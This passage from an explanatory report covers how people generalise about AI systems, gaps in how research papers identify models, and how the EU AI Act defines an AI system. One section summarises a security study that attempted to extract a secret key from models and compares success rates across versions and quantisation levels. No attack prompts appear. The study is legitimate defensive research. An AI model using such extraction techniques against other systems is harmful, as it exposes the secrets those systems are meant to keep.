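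The other two rows come from a second study, with 684 participants, in which the assistant was named Ezal. Here the sabotage changed opinions of AIs in general but not of humans in general. The two studies differed in several ways, so it isn't clear whether the name, the broader groups, or asking everyone about both AIs and humans explains the different result.

Manoli and colleagues describe the second result as a double standard in which people judge AIs more harshly, but even after the sabotage, participants thought AIs less likely than humans to act immorally. It is also reasonable for one bad example to change people's opinion of AIs more than their opinion of humanity, because everyone has met hundreds of people, while many participants had little experience of AI.

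The second study comes closest to the critics' complaint, since "AIs in general" could include a sepsis score or a Go program. But the researchers didn't ask about any such system. If the participants thought of chatbots when they read "AIs", as many of Pew's respondents did, they may have generalised only from one digital assistant to others like it. The story was also far-fetched, and the researchers excluded about 18 per cent of recruits for failing checks, such as a question about whether the assistant was a human or an AI.

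### From one task to another

People also have to guess what a single system can do from the few things they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, treat this guess as a function, which they call the human generalisation function. Its input is a question and the model's answer to it, and its output is a person's belief that the model will get another question right.

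They collected 18,972 examples of such guesses, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, maths and moral philosophy. Each participant first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the AI's answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other at all. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for instance, would probably not affect what they expected in arithmetic. People therefore generalise more selectively than the critics' account suggests. However, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. Both findings could be true if people connect physics with maths but not maths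 with sitcoms.

People can misjudge what a model will do even when they generalise only to a very similar task. Llama-2, a language model from Meta, correctly worked out where a football player ended up after a series of swaps. Participants who saw this became more confident that it would solve another puzzle with almost the same wording, but it failed.

### Why a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues use an example from maths to show how a more capable model can give worse results. Model A can do arithmetic and nothing else. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, strangely, not the simpler calculus with one variable. After trying both, a user correctly concludes that A is only good for arithmetic. She sees B solve a hard calculus problem and concludes that it can do all of maths. If there are 100 questions of each kind, the results are:

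| | Questions she gives it | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 in arithmetic | 100 | 0 |
| Model B | 100 in arithmetic, 200 in calculus | 200 | 100 |

B can answer everything A can and more, but it is right on only two thirds of the work she gives it. She would have been better off with A if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. If the harm and the good are equal, the two models tie at 100.

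To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers fitted a small language model to the survey data to estimate what people would expect. They then scored how well these estimates matched the actual answers of eight models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, which suits someone who uses a model whenever it is more likely than not to be right, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and the other seven scored between 0.466 and 0.528. When mistakes were penalised so heavily that a user would need to be 99 per cent sure the model was right before using it, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest, at 0.392.

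These figures do show a reversal, but it is small, and the score is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on estimated beliefs. No one in the study chose which jobs to give GPT-4, and all eight models are now old.

### Expecting AI to be like a person

The user in the calculus example made a sensible mistake, since a person who can do multivariable calculus can nearly always do simpler calculus. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested for this reasoning using 414 maths problems from an international school test. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82 per cent of them, compared with 67 per cent for people. How hard people found a problem did not help predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

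Participants expected ChatGPT to struggle with problems that people find hard, although the link was about half as strong as when other participants predicted how a person would do. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one. So participants allowed for some difference between ChatGPT and a human, but too little.

This could lead to poor decisions. In another experiment, participants chose whether to give maths problems to people or to an AI, with these success rates:

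| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that are easy for people | 78% | 66% |
| Problems that are hard for people | 23% | 66% |

The best plan is to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. With equal numbers of each, this plan gets 72 per cent right, while giving everything to the AI gets 66 per cent. Participants made 60 practice choices, learning after each whether the one they had picked succeeded, and then made a final decision.

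When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34 per cent of participants gave it everything. When the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box", only 15 per cent did, and the share who chose the best plan rose from 55 to 73 per cent. Only 117 people took part, but both groups dealt with an AI, and making it seem less human was enough to improve their decisions.

Dreyfuss and Raux also measured what people did outside the laboratory, which few of these studies do. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents useless answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some answers were understandable mistakes and others were bizarre. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to fit the seat is an understandable mistake, while advice on baby food is a bizarre one.

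Afterwards, 49 per cent of those who had seen understandable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over a link to articles, compared with 39 per cent of those who had seen bizarre ones. Only 3.3 per cent of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3 per cent of the second (about 6) then used Dewey. Most of Dewey's answers were good, so some parents probably avoided a useful tool because they expected a competent adviser to make only human mistakes.

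People show the same habit with a somewhat newer model and with choices that have no correct answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) offered people a bonus for predicting what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in problems about risk, patience, sharing money and strategy. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the participants' own average choice than to GPT-4o's choice. Individual participants also tended to expect GPT-4o to share their preferences.

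He and colleagues show mathematically that improving the AI can then leave its users worse off. In their model, the loss from letting the AI decide grows with the square of the gap between its choice and the ideal one. Suppose a user loses 4 units through effort and mistakes when she decides for herself, and she notices only half of the AI's gap. If the gap is 5, the true loss from letting the AI decide is 25. She expects it to be 2.5², or about 6, so she decides for herself and loses 4. If the developer then reduces the gap to 3, she expects a loss of 1.5², or about 2, so she lets the AI decide and loses 9.

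In all of these experiments, the mistaken expectation comes from experience with people. Participants could make this mistake without confusing a language model with a risk score or a rule-based system. The instructor who asked ChatGPT about his students' essays may have made the same kind of mistake.

### Does knowing more about AI help?

There is only weak evidence that people make these mistakes because they don't know how AI works, or that teaching them would help. Longoni and colleagues gave 502 people a 16-question test on AI and algorithms, and those who did well generalised from a failed algorithm about as much as those who did badly. A study by He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of generative AI predicted GPT-4o's choices better. In the Searchlight survey, regular chatbot users were no better than others at describing how chatbots work.

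HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes experiments with about 500 people. Those who used ChatGPT did better on the tasks but overestimated how well they had done. One of the researchers said AI literacy can be very technical and doesn't really help people use these systems well.

Knowledge seems to affect how willing people are to use AI. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel report a series of studies which found that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it. When they asked several groups to predict the result, between 64 and 74 per cent of each group expected the opposite.

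In one study, 234 students took a 25-question test about AI and rated how much of four written assignments they would leave to a chatbot, from 1 (nothing) to 5 (everything). Ratings were 0.05 points lower for each extra correct answer, or about half a point lower for ten. In another study, with 401 people, those with lower scores reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months.

Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI considered it less capable and feared it more, yet were more willing to use it, apparently because it seemed magical to them. This greater willingness appeared for tasks that seem to need something distinctly human, such as a sense of humour. For tasks that people already associate with machines, such as calculation, people who knew more about AI were more willing to use it.

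These results fit poorly with the idea that people misuse AI because they overestimate what it can do. However, the results are correlations, because the researchers measured what people knew and did not teach them anything. Willingness to use AI also doesn't show misuse, since a student who asks a chatbot for ideas and then writes the essay herself may be using it well.

### When generalising is reasonable

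People can't test every system from scratch, so they have to generalise to some extent. How far they should go depends on what the systems have in common. Suppose that 30 per cent of American states have a benefit system with a serious fault and that Arkansas turns out to be one of them. If Kentucky runs the same software on the same kind of records, it almost certainly has the fault too. If the two systems have nothing in common, the risk in Kentucky is still 30 per cent. A person who thinks there is an even chance that they are the same should put the risk at:

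0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 30% = 65%

If the chance that they are the same is only one in ten, the answer is 37 per cent. Either way, it makes sense to worry more about Kentucky than before. It also makes sense to worry more than after a mistake by an Arkansas official, because the two states can buy copies of the same program, whereas their officials are different people. Some of the difference that Longoni and colleagues found may therefore reflect good judgement.

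The same reasoning applies to language models. Because they share many errors, a false answer from one is a good reason to check another, but not to expect a fault in a hospital's sepsis score, which was not trained on the same text and does not write answers.

The football puzzles showed that a model's performance on one task is a weak guide to its performance on another, even when the two have similar wording or subject matter. A user who wants a model to summarise a hundred contracts would learn more by checking its summaries of ten of them than by seeing it pass a law exam.

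A newspaper reader who learns that "AI" wrongly cut someone's benefits in another state usually can't tell how worried to be about her own benefits. She would need to know who supplied the software, what records it used, and whether her state uses the same software and records, and she wouldn't learn any of this if the newspaper said "algorithm" instead.

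## A review of 91 studies of AI in government

In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, published in June 2026, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues checked whether researchers who study AI in government distinguish between different kinds of system. They examined 91 highly cited papers from 2019 to 2025. More than half did not include enough detail to show what kind of system they were about, and 41 per cent contained at least one conclusion that the system studied could not support.

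### Five classes of system

Rystrøm and colleagues treat a technical difference between AI systems as important only if it changes what officials or citizens can do, such as inspect the reasoning behind a decision, contest the decision, or hold someone responsible for it. They put random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, in the same class as neural networks because even experts can't follow how either reaches a particular result, although the two work differently.

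The rule produces five classes, each separated from the one before by a question:

| Class | Question that separates it from the class before | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | None (people wrote the rules) | Software that decides benefit claims in Florida |
| Glass-box | Did the rules come from data? | A child-welfare risk score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania |
| Black-box | Is the learned logic too complex for experts to inspect? | Amazon's abandoned tool for screening job applicants |
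| General-purpose | Did the developer train the model for general use before anyone adapted it to this task? | New York City's chatbot for business owners |
| Agentic | Does it act over time, rather than just respond? | Bürokratt, an Estonian government assistant still in development |

Robodebt would be in the first class. The next two classes divide what this report calls predictive models. The original sepsis model was a regression formula that hospitals could read, so it counts as glass-box. Its replacement is made of many small decision trees and is probably black-box. This difference matters to a doctor who wants to know why a patient's score went up, but much less to a hospital testing the model's accuracy.

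The last class, agentic systems, is less clearly defined. Rystrøm and colleagues define it as a subset of general-purpose systems, but they also give self-driving cars as an example. OpenAI's boat-racing agent acted over many steps, but its developers trained it for a single game. Classifying it by the question about general training would therefore leave it in the black-box class, along with the tool that screened job applicants.

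### What the papers left out

For each year, the researchers chose the eight most-cited papers from public administration journals and the eight most-cited from digital government journals. They removed papers that used AI only as a research tool. A language model picked out the main claims in each remaining paper, and a human coder read the whole paper, corrected the list and made all the judgements. For each paper, the coder compared the system studied with the systems mentioned as reasons for the research and the systems covered by the conclusions.

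| Problem | Papers | Share of 91 |
|---|---|---|
| Too little detail to place the system studied | 50 | 55% |
| Motivated by a different kind of system from the one studied | 28 | 31% |
| Conclusions broader than the evidence supports | 37 | 41% |

A paper has the second problem if, for example, it opens with the dangers of opaque risk scores and then studies a benefit calculator with hand-written rules. Readers may conclude that nobody can inspect the calculator's rules, when anyone with the source code could read them. The review's coders were supposed to ignore mismatches that made no difference to the argument.

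Of the papers the coders could classify, 19 studied black-box systems, 11 general-purpose systems, four glass-box systems and two hand-coded systems. None studied agents. Rystrøm and colleagues attribute the prevalence of black-box systems partly to timing. Much of the basic literature appeared between 2019 and 2022, when black-box models were the newest technology. A Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, probably caused by such a model, had also drawn many researchers to the subject.

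They found no significant change in any of the three rates over time. But with only 9 to 17 papers a year, they could easily have missed a change. For example, a fall from 50 per cent in the 29 papers of 2019–2021 to 30 per cent in the 48 papers of 2023–2025 would not have been statistically significant in a simple comparison of the two periods.

### Does an agency need its own data?

Papers on AI in government often say that an agency needs large amounts of good data to train AI. This is true of a predictive model like the benefit office's overpayment score, but not of a language model that the office buys to draft letters, because the developer has already trained it. An official who applied this claim to both might spend years collecting records before trying a tool that didn't need them.

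The office would still need some data for other purposes. It would have to put the current regulations into the model's context and test the letters on real cases. As an example of what can happen without enough local testing, Rystrøm and colleagues cite New York City's chatbot, which wrongly told business owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips.

Conclusions about explanations also transfer poorly from risk scores to language models. For a black-box risk score, researchers usually take "explaining" a decision to mean showing how the model's calculations produced the score. A language model can write out reasons, and an official can check some of them without looking inside the model. If the reason given in a letter is that a claimant's wages came late, the official can check her payslips. That may be enough for her to contest the decision, but an auditor looking for hidden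 bias needs more, because the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that shaped its answer.

One paper in the review, by Wirtz and colleagues, presents opacity, biased training data and autonomous learning as challenges of AI in general. But its table of applications includes rule-based systems, which have no training data and don't learn.

Rystrøm and colleagues make a similar slip themselves. They write that a claim about AI's lack of transparency may hold for every system that learns from data, but the systems in their glass-box class learn from data and experts can inspect them.

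### How reliable the percentages are

One person coded each paper, and a second checked every claim that had led to a flag. The second coder could remove a flag but not add one, so problems that the first coder missed stayed out of the count, which lowers all three figures. The second coder also knew that a colleague had already found a problem, and may have been readier to agree than someone reading the paper fresh, which would raise the figures. The second coders removed 20 of 148 flags, or 14 per cent.

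Rystrøm and colleagues call their figures conservative because of the one-way check, but other choices push upwards. A single flagged claim was enough to count a whole paper as overgeneralising. Suppose that each paper draws four conclusions and that each has a 12 per cent chance of being too broad, independently of the others. The share of papers with at least one such conclusion is then:

1 − 0.88⁴ = 40%

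So a rate of 41 per cent is compatible with most of the conclusions in these papers being sound.

The instructions to coders also differed between the problems. Coders were told to "be aggressive" in classing a system as underspecified, even when they could plausibly guess what it was, which raises the 55 per cent. For the other two problems they were told to "give leeway", which lowers the 31 and 41 per cent. The definition of an underspecified paper is also unclear. In one place, a paper is underspecified if any of its descriptions of the system studied is too vague, and in another, only if all of them are. If the coders used the stricter definition, the looser one would have given a figure of at least 55 per cent.

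The choice of highly cited papers probably raises the figures too. Literature reviews and conceptual papers attract many citations and make up 33 of the 91. They often describe no particular system, so the coders judged them by their main examples or their general account of AI. Citations also take years to build up, which favours older work, and newer papers are more likely to be about a named product such as ChatGPT, which is easy to classify. The coders also flagged many papers because their general claims about "AI" don't hold for agents, although some of those papers came out before such agents were in use. The claims in those earlier papers are now outdated, but nobody writing at the time could have been expected to make the distinction.

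The review doesn't estimate how often two coders would independently reach the same judgement. Rystrøm and colleagues say it was not feasible to have two people code enough papers to measure agreement. The margin of error in the review's figures is therefore unknown, though the missing estimate doesn't bias them in either direction.

Even if the percentages are right, they describe only what researchers wrote, and a researcher who writes "AI" may know exactly which system she studied. Rystrøm and colleagues also didn't look for agencies that had bought or misused a system because of one of these papers. Their advice to researchers is easy to follow in any case. Researchers should give enough detail for a reader to answer the questions that separate the classes. If they can't find those details, they should report what they do know, such as the supplier and the system's inputs and outputs,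 and say what remains uncertain.

### Security papers that just say "GPT-4"

If a paper says only that it tested GPT-4, readers know the class of system but may not know the exact model, and versions can behave differently. In December 2025, Evertz, Risse and colleagues published *Chasing Shadows*, a review of security research on language models. It covers 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 at eight leading security and software engineering conferences. Of these, 53 (73.6 per cent) gave too little detail to identify the exact model, and another nine gave too little detail for some of their models. None of the papers discussed the problem.

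A paper failed if it omitted even one required detail, such as the dated version of GPT-4o or, for a model with public weights, the level of quantisation (how coarsely the weights are rounded to save memory).

Counts in other fields vary widely, partly because the reviews apply different standards. Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, found that only one of 137 studies fully described the version of the chatbot it tested. *LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) reports that researchers gave the specific version for 65 of the 69 research tasks in which they had used a language model. Another review of software engineering research, *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025), found that only 8 of 85 articles did not name a model at all. But of the 18 articles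 it examined closely, ten did not give the minor version.

Evertz and colleagues did measure agreement between the two people who independently reviewed each paper. Agreement on whether the model was identifiable was 0.69, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers also judged that 47 per cent of papers at least partly applied findings about some models to other, untested models, but their agreement on this was only 0.27. The 41 per cent in the government review rests on a similar judgement, so it is probably much less certain than the 55 per cent for missing detail.

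### What the missing version can hide

Evertz and colleagues also tested how much the model version matters. They rebuilt a published method for detecting hate speech, whose authors had identified their model only as GPT-4, and ran it with three models on posts from X, formerly Twitter.

| Model | Accuracy | Hateful posts caught | Flagged posts that were hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 89% | 82% | 87% |
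| gpt-4-0125-preview | 77% | 41% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 82% | 62% | 88% |

The second and third models use a stricter standard for what counts as hate. A website that chose the method based on the first row could miss more than half of the hateful posts if it used the second model.

Evertz and colleagues loosely describe these as versions of the same base model. Elsewhere they list the second under GPT-4 Turbo, and OpenAI gave the third its own name, GPT-4.1. The experiment is better evidence that "GPT-4" is a vague description than that one product changes greatly between updates.

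Their other experiment compares actual versions of the same product. They gave each model a key to keep secret and made about 1,000 attempts to extract it. The attacks succeeded 4.6 per cent of the time against one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1 per cent against the next, newer version. The success rates for the two versions of GPT-4 were 9.6 and 8.1 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

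Quantisation, which rounds a model's weights, had larger effects, raising attacks' success rate in some cases and lowering it in others. The coarsest rounding raised the rate from 18 to 70 per cent in one distributor's copy of CodeLlama, a model from Meta, but lowered it from 6 to 2 per cent in Llama 2. With 4-bit rounding, attacks on CodeLlama succeeded 15 per cent of the time with one distributor's copy and 58 per cent with another's. Evertz and colleagues present these results as illustrations and don't claim that effects of this size are typical.

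Stating the exact version lets readers know what a result applies to, but they may not be able to repeat the test if the company has withdrawn that model. For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) collected 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. For 42 per cent of these mentions, the company had already withdrawn the model when the paper came out or was due to withdraw it within two years. A hospital that reads such a paper may have to repeat the study's questions on a model it can still buy.

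## How the EU AI Act defines an AI system

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses one definition of an AI system for all technologies, in Article 3(1). Companies that could be fined under the Act need to know whether it applies to them. The definition depends mostly on the word "infers", and it is still unclear whether an ordinary regression formula does this.

### The seven elements

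The European Commission, the EU's executive, first published its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* in February 2025. The guidelines divide the Act's definition into seven elements. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The table applies each element to Robodebt's income averaging, as if a European benefit office had used it.

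| Words of Article 3(1) | What they require | Does income averaging meet this? |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Hardware and software | Yes |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | Some independence from human control | Yes |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Nothing, since "may" makes it optional | Not needed |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | A goal, whether programmed in or apparent from behaviour | Yes, finding overpayments |
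| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | A method derived from data or encoded knowledge | No |
| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | An output such as these | Yes, debts |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | An effect outside the program | Yes, bills to real people |

Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, cite the legal scholar Philipp Hacker for the point that conventional software can meet every element of the Act's definition except inference. A payroll program would be an example.

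The Act's autonomy requirement excludes very few systems. *Recital 12*, one of the introductory passages that explain the Act's articles, defines autonomy as some independence from human involvement. According to the Commission, a program that needs a person to type in the data still has enough autonomy if it then produces the output by itself.

### From a list of techniques to the OECD's wording

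The Commission's first draft, in 2021, defined AI partly by a list of techniques that included machine learning, general statistical methods and optimisation. Critics objected that this definition would cover much conventional software. According to Poretschkin and Naeven, the Council, which represents the member governments, then replaced the list with two recitals, one of which named logistic regression as a kind of machine learning. The final Act's definition doesn't mention regression.

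EU lawmakers closely followed the definition of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Both definitions describe a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The OECD's version, revised in 2023, adds in a separate sentence that AI systems vary in autonomy and adaptiveness. The Act includes these two traits in the definition itself, and the Commission treats autonomy as a necessary condition. The shared wording makes it easier for a company to use one definition in several countries. But the OECD wrote its definition for a recommendation to governments, where a vague boundary matters less than in a law that imposes fines.

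### What "infers" means

Engineers usually use "inference" to mean running a trained model on a new case. Recital 12 uses the word more broadly, to cover both obtaining outputs and deriving "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". Every program obtains outputs from inputs, so the second meaning is mostly what distinguishes AI from other software, and it mainly concerns how developers build the system.

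In the housing benefit example, a programmer typed in the income limit, but the weights in the overpayment formula came from old claims. On a plain reading of the recital, only the formula was derived from data.

Under recital 12, a system can infer by learning from data or by using "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", so hand-written systems can also meet the definition. The Commission's example is an early expert system for medical diagnosis, in which developers encoded the knowledge of many doctors and the program drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms. Yet the same recital excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons", and people wrote the expert system's rules too. Presumably the expert system still qualifies because it combines its rules to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down in advance.

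The guidelines don't apply this distinction consistently. They list search among the methods that enable inference, then exclude a chess program that works by searching through possible moves. They count early medical expert systems as AI but later mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". A benefit office whose software chains together hundreds of hand-written rules could not be sure from the guidelines whether that software counted as AI.

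### What the Commission leaves out

The Commission names four kinds of system that fall outside the definition:

| Exclusion | Examples |
|---|---|
| Basic data processing | A database filter that finds last month's customers, software that averages survey answers, a chart of sales by region |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that looks ahead and scores positions with a hand-written formula |
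| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average |
| Improving mathematical optimisation | A learned model that speeds up a weather simulation, or one that helps a satellite divide up its bandwidth |

The Commission excludes these systems for different reasons. It excludes the database filter because people wrote its rules. It excludes the weather model, which learned from data, because its purpose is to speed up an established calculation. It excludes the temperature forecast because of how it performs, even though the Commission accepts that such systems may technically count as machine learning.

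In its guidance, the Commission also treats the use of a system "in consolidated manner for many years" as one sign that it does no more than basic data processing. The Commission thus follows the old habit of no longer calling a technique AI once it works. But age is a poor guide to risk, because people may trust an old formula with more important decisions than a new one.

### Four systems

| System | Under the definition | Words that decide it |
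|---|---|---|
| Income averaging by fixed rules | Outside | "rules defined solely by natural persons" |
| Regression that scores sepsis risk | In dispute | "derive models", against "basic data processing" |
| Chatbot built on a language model | Inside | "learn from data" |
| Game-playing agent trained by reward | Inside | "learn from data" |

A chatbot built on a language model clearly meets the Act's definition of an AI system. The European Commission gives language models that learn to predict the next token as an example of machine learning. Their weights normally stay fixed in use, but the definition doesn't require a system to adapt. ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, would probably fall outside the definition because Weizenbaum wrote its rules by hand.

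The boat-racing agent meets the Act's definition for a similar reason. The guidelines list reinforcement learning as a kind of machine learning and "cumulative reward" as an example of an explicit objective, and a computer game is a virtual environment. KataGo, which learned Go by playing itself, also meets the definition. The hand-written chess program does not, although to a player both are programs that are good at a board game.

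The sepsis score is harder to classify because of one confusing sentence in the guidelines. There, the guidelines exclude systems used to improve optimisation, or to speed up or approximate established optimisation methods "such as linear or logistic regression methods", because these systems can infer but "do not transcend 'basic data processing'". Poretschkin and Naeven point out that this contradicts recital 12, under which the capacity to infer is what goes beyond basic data processing. They also find no real connection between regression models and speeding up optimisation.

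One reading is that the Commission meant to exclude all regression models, which would put the original sepsis model outside the definition. On the other reading, fitting a formula's weights to patient records already derives a model from data, so the sepsis model is inside. The second reading fits the Act better, because the sepsis score doesn't speed up any other calculation and its output is a prediction about a patient, the first kind of output named in Article 3(1).

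The exclusion for simple prediction could also cause problems here. It covers systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". The original sepsis model ranked patients no better than chance before doctors had begun to act, so the exclusion, read literally, might exempt it from the Act because it performs poorly. The Commission is very unlikely to have intended this, since nearly all of its examples are systems that simply predict an average.

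Epic's second version, made of decision trees, is much more clearly inside. Poretschkin and Naeven sort systems into five levels by how much the data shape them:

- At level 0, people fix everything.
- At level 1, the data set the weights in a formula whose form people chose.
- At level 2, the data also select among options that people listed, such as which inputs to keep.
- At level 3, the data build the structure itself, as in a decision tree.
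- At level 4, the system also learns its own way of representing the input, as neural networks do.

They place level 0 outside the definition and levels 3 and 4 inside, and leave levels 1 and 2 open.

### Two scorecards, one of them AI

To show how thin the line can be, Poretschkin and Naeven built two credit scorecards from the same 150,000 borrower records. Both used logistic regression to turn facts about a borrower into points. In the first, a decision tree chose where to divide each fact into bands, and an automatic procedure chose which facts to use. In the second, a person made both choices. The points for earlier payments made 30 to 59 days late came out almost the same:

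| Late payments | Points, automated version | Points, manual version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| One | −13 | −14 |
| Two or more | −28 | −29 |

On both scorecards, 20 more points double the odds that the borrower will repay, so one point changes the odds by about 3.5 per cent (a factor of 2^(1/20)). Both also had an AUC of 0.85, which means they were equally good at separating borrowers who defaulted from those who didn't. Yet the automated scorecard reaches level 3 and counts as AI, while the manual one is at level 1 and may not count as AI.

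A rejected applicant would have the same complaint about either scorecard. A lender who wanted to avoid the Act could have an employee choose the bands by hand and lose almost no accuracy. In Poretschkin and Naeven's view, replacing all the tree's bands with the employee's own would be enough to avoid the Act, but merging two of the tree's bands would not.

### One definition, several sets of rules

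The Commission expects the vast majority of systems that meet the Act's definition of AI to face no requirements under it. For example, an agent that plays a boat game for research meets the definition but has no requirements to comply with. The Act bans a few practices, imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, and requires openness about some others, such as chatbots and generated images.

A system is high-risk if it falls into one of two groups. The first is certain regulated products that need an outside assessment, and the parts that keep those products safe. The second is a list of uses, including credit scoring and decisions to grant or reclaim essential public benefits. Robodebt's purpose is therefore on the list, but the Act does not cover its technology. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that not every automated decision-making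 system falls within the Act.

The same language model can fall under different rules depending on its use. If a benefit office began deciding claims with a general chatbot that wasn't previously high-risk, the office could take on the provider's legal duties. Under the draft, a supplier that markets a chatbot for every purpose can't avoid high-risk status just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

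The Act places separate duties on companies that make general-purpose models, the large models that chatbots run on. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates these models based on their capabilities and AI systems based on their risks.

Many of the Act's duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left the definition of an AI system unchanged.

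| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definition and the first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including openness about chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as credit scoring |
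| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products, such as medical devices |

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. High-risk systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The dispute over regression has therefore had little practical effect so far. The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. Only one had been published in final form by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments only provided more time and that the demands on high-risk systems remain excessive.

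### Where the differences come back

Although one definition covers all the technologies, some duties depend on how a system was built. A high-risk system that learned from data must meet standards for its training data, while one built without training, such as an expert system, needs suitable data only for testing.

The Digital Omnibus goes further by listing codes for the outside bodies that assess some high-risk systems. One group of codes covers symbolic AI and expert systems, and another covers machine learning, divided by whether the system handles tables, sound, text or images, or learns from its environment. Generative AI has its own code, as do emerging technologies, including agents. Lawmakers used one term to set the Act's scope, but they needed these narrower categories to make sure that assessors are competent to examine the systems they are sent.

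### For and against a broad definition

The main argument against listing techniques is that lists go out of date. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) gives this as the reason for the Act's broad approach. Poretschkin and Naeven cite Giusella Finocchiaro, who warned that a list might leave out future technologies, and Joshua Ellul, who doubted that lawmakers could update one fast enough. A list would also encourage companies to switch to a technique that wasn't on it. The two scorecards show that companies can also evade a test based on inference, but only with systems near the boundary. They couldn't do this with a modern chatbot, because nobody could build one by hand.

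Others have complained that the definition covers too much. Martin Ebers and colleagues, and Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, criticized the 2021 draft for this, but that draft was much broader than the final text. Credit industry representatives have since questioned whether logistic regression should count as AI. They are right that the method is old and that experts can read its formulas. But lenders commonly use it for credit scoring, which lawmakers put on the high-risk list. Excluding it would exempt many of the systems that the credit scoring entry seems intended to cover.

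The opposite complaint is that the definition excludes harmful rule-based systems. The Act's ban on social scoring, for example, covers only AI systems, so it would probably not stop a government from ranking citizens with a hand-written table of points. Rules for all automated decisions, like those the Robodebt royal commission and Kate Chaney called for in Australia, would avoid this gap. But they would also cover many harmless programs unless lawmakers limited them to serious decisions. Jonas Schuett, whom Poretschkin and Naeven also cite, argues that regulation should not rely on a definition of AI at all.

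### Law for systems that aren't AI

A system outside the definition is still subject to other laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, whether or not they involve AI. The Digital Omnibus confirms that the AI Act doesn't affect this regulation. A sepsis score sold in Europe would probably have to meet the rules for medical devices, even if a court decided that regression isn't AI.

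Ordinary benefit law would matter most for a scheme like Robodebt, as it did in Australia, but there it stopped the scheme only after years of false debts. The AI Act's high-risk duties include managing risks and testing a system before it goes into use, which might have exposed the fault before the first letter went out. An agency has no such duties under the Act if its program isn't AI.

A Bulgarian dispute over unpaid phone bills raises the same issue. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) describes a customer who argues that his phone company's automatic billing falls under Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI systems. In November 2024 the Bulgarian court sent the Court of Justice 17 questions. If the billing program only multiplies usage by fixed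 prices, the same defence applies as for income averaging. Phone billing also isn't on the Act's high-risk list. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) concludes that the claim can't yet succeed under Article 86.

The Bulgarian court also asked about two EU consumer laws, one on unfair contract terms and one on the information sellers must give. The customer can rely on both without showing that the billing software is AI.

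## The proposal to stop saying AI

Some critics want people to stop using the term "AI", or at least to use it much less. In March 2022, the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law stopped using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" in its own work. Its director, Tucker (2022), explained the decision in *Artifice and Intelligence*, writing that the phrase "artificial intelligence" now serves mainly to "obfuscate, alienate, and glamorize".

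The center adopted four guidelines. Its staff would describe a technology as specifically as possible, admit what they couldn't find out because a company or government kept it secret, name the companies responsible, and attribute actions to people, never to the technology. The table gives shortened versions of Tucker's examples.

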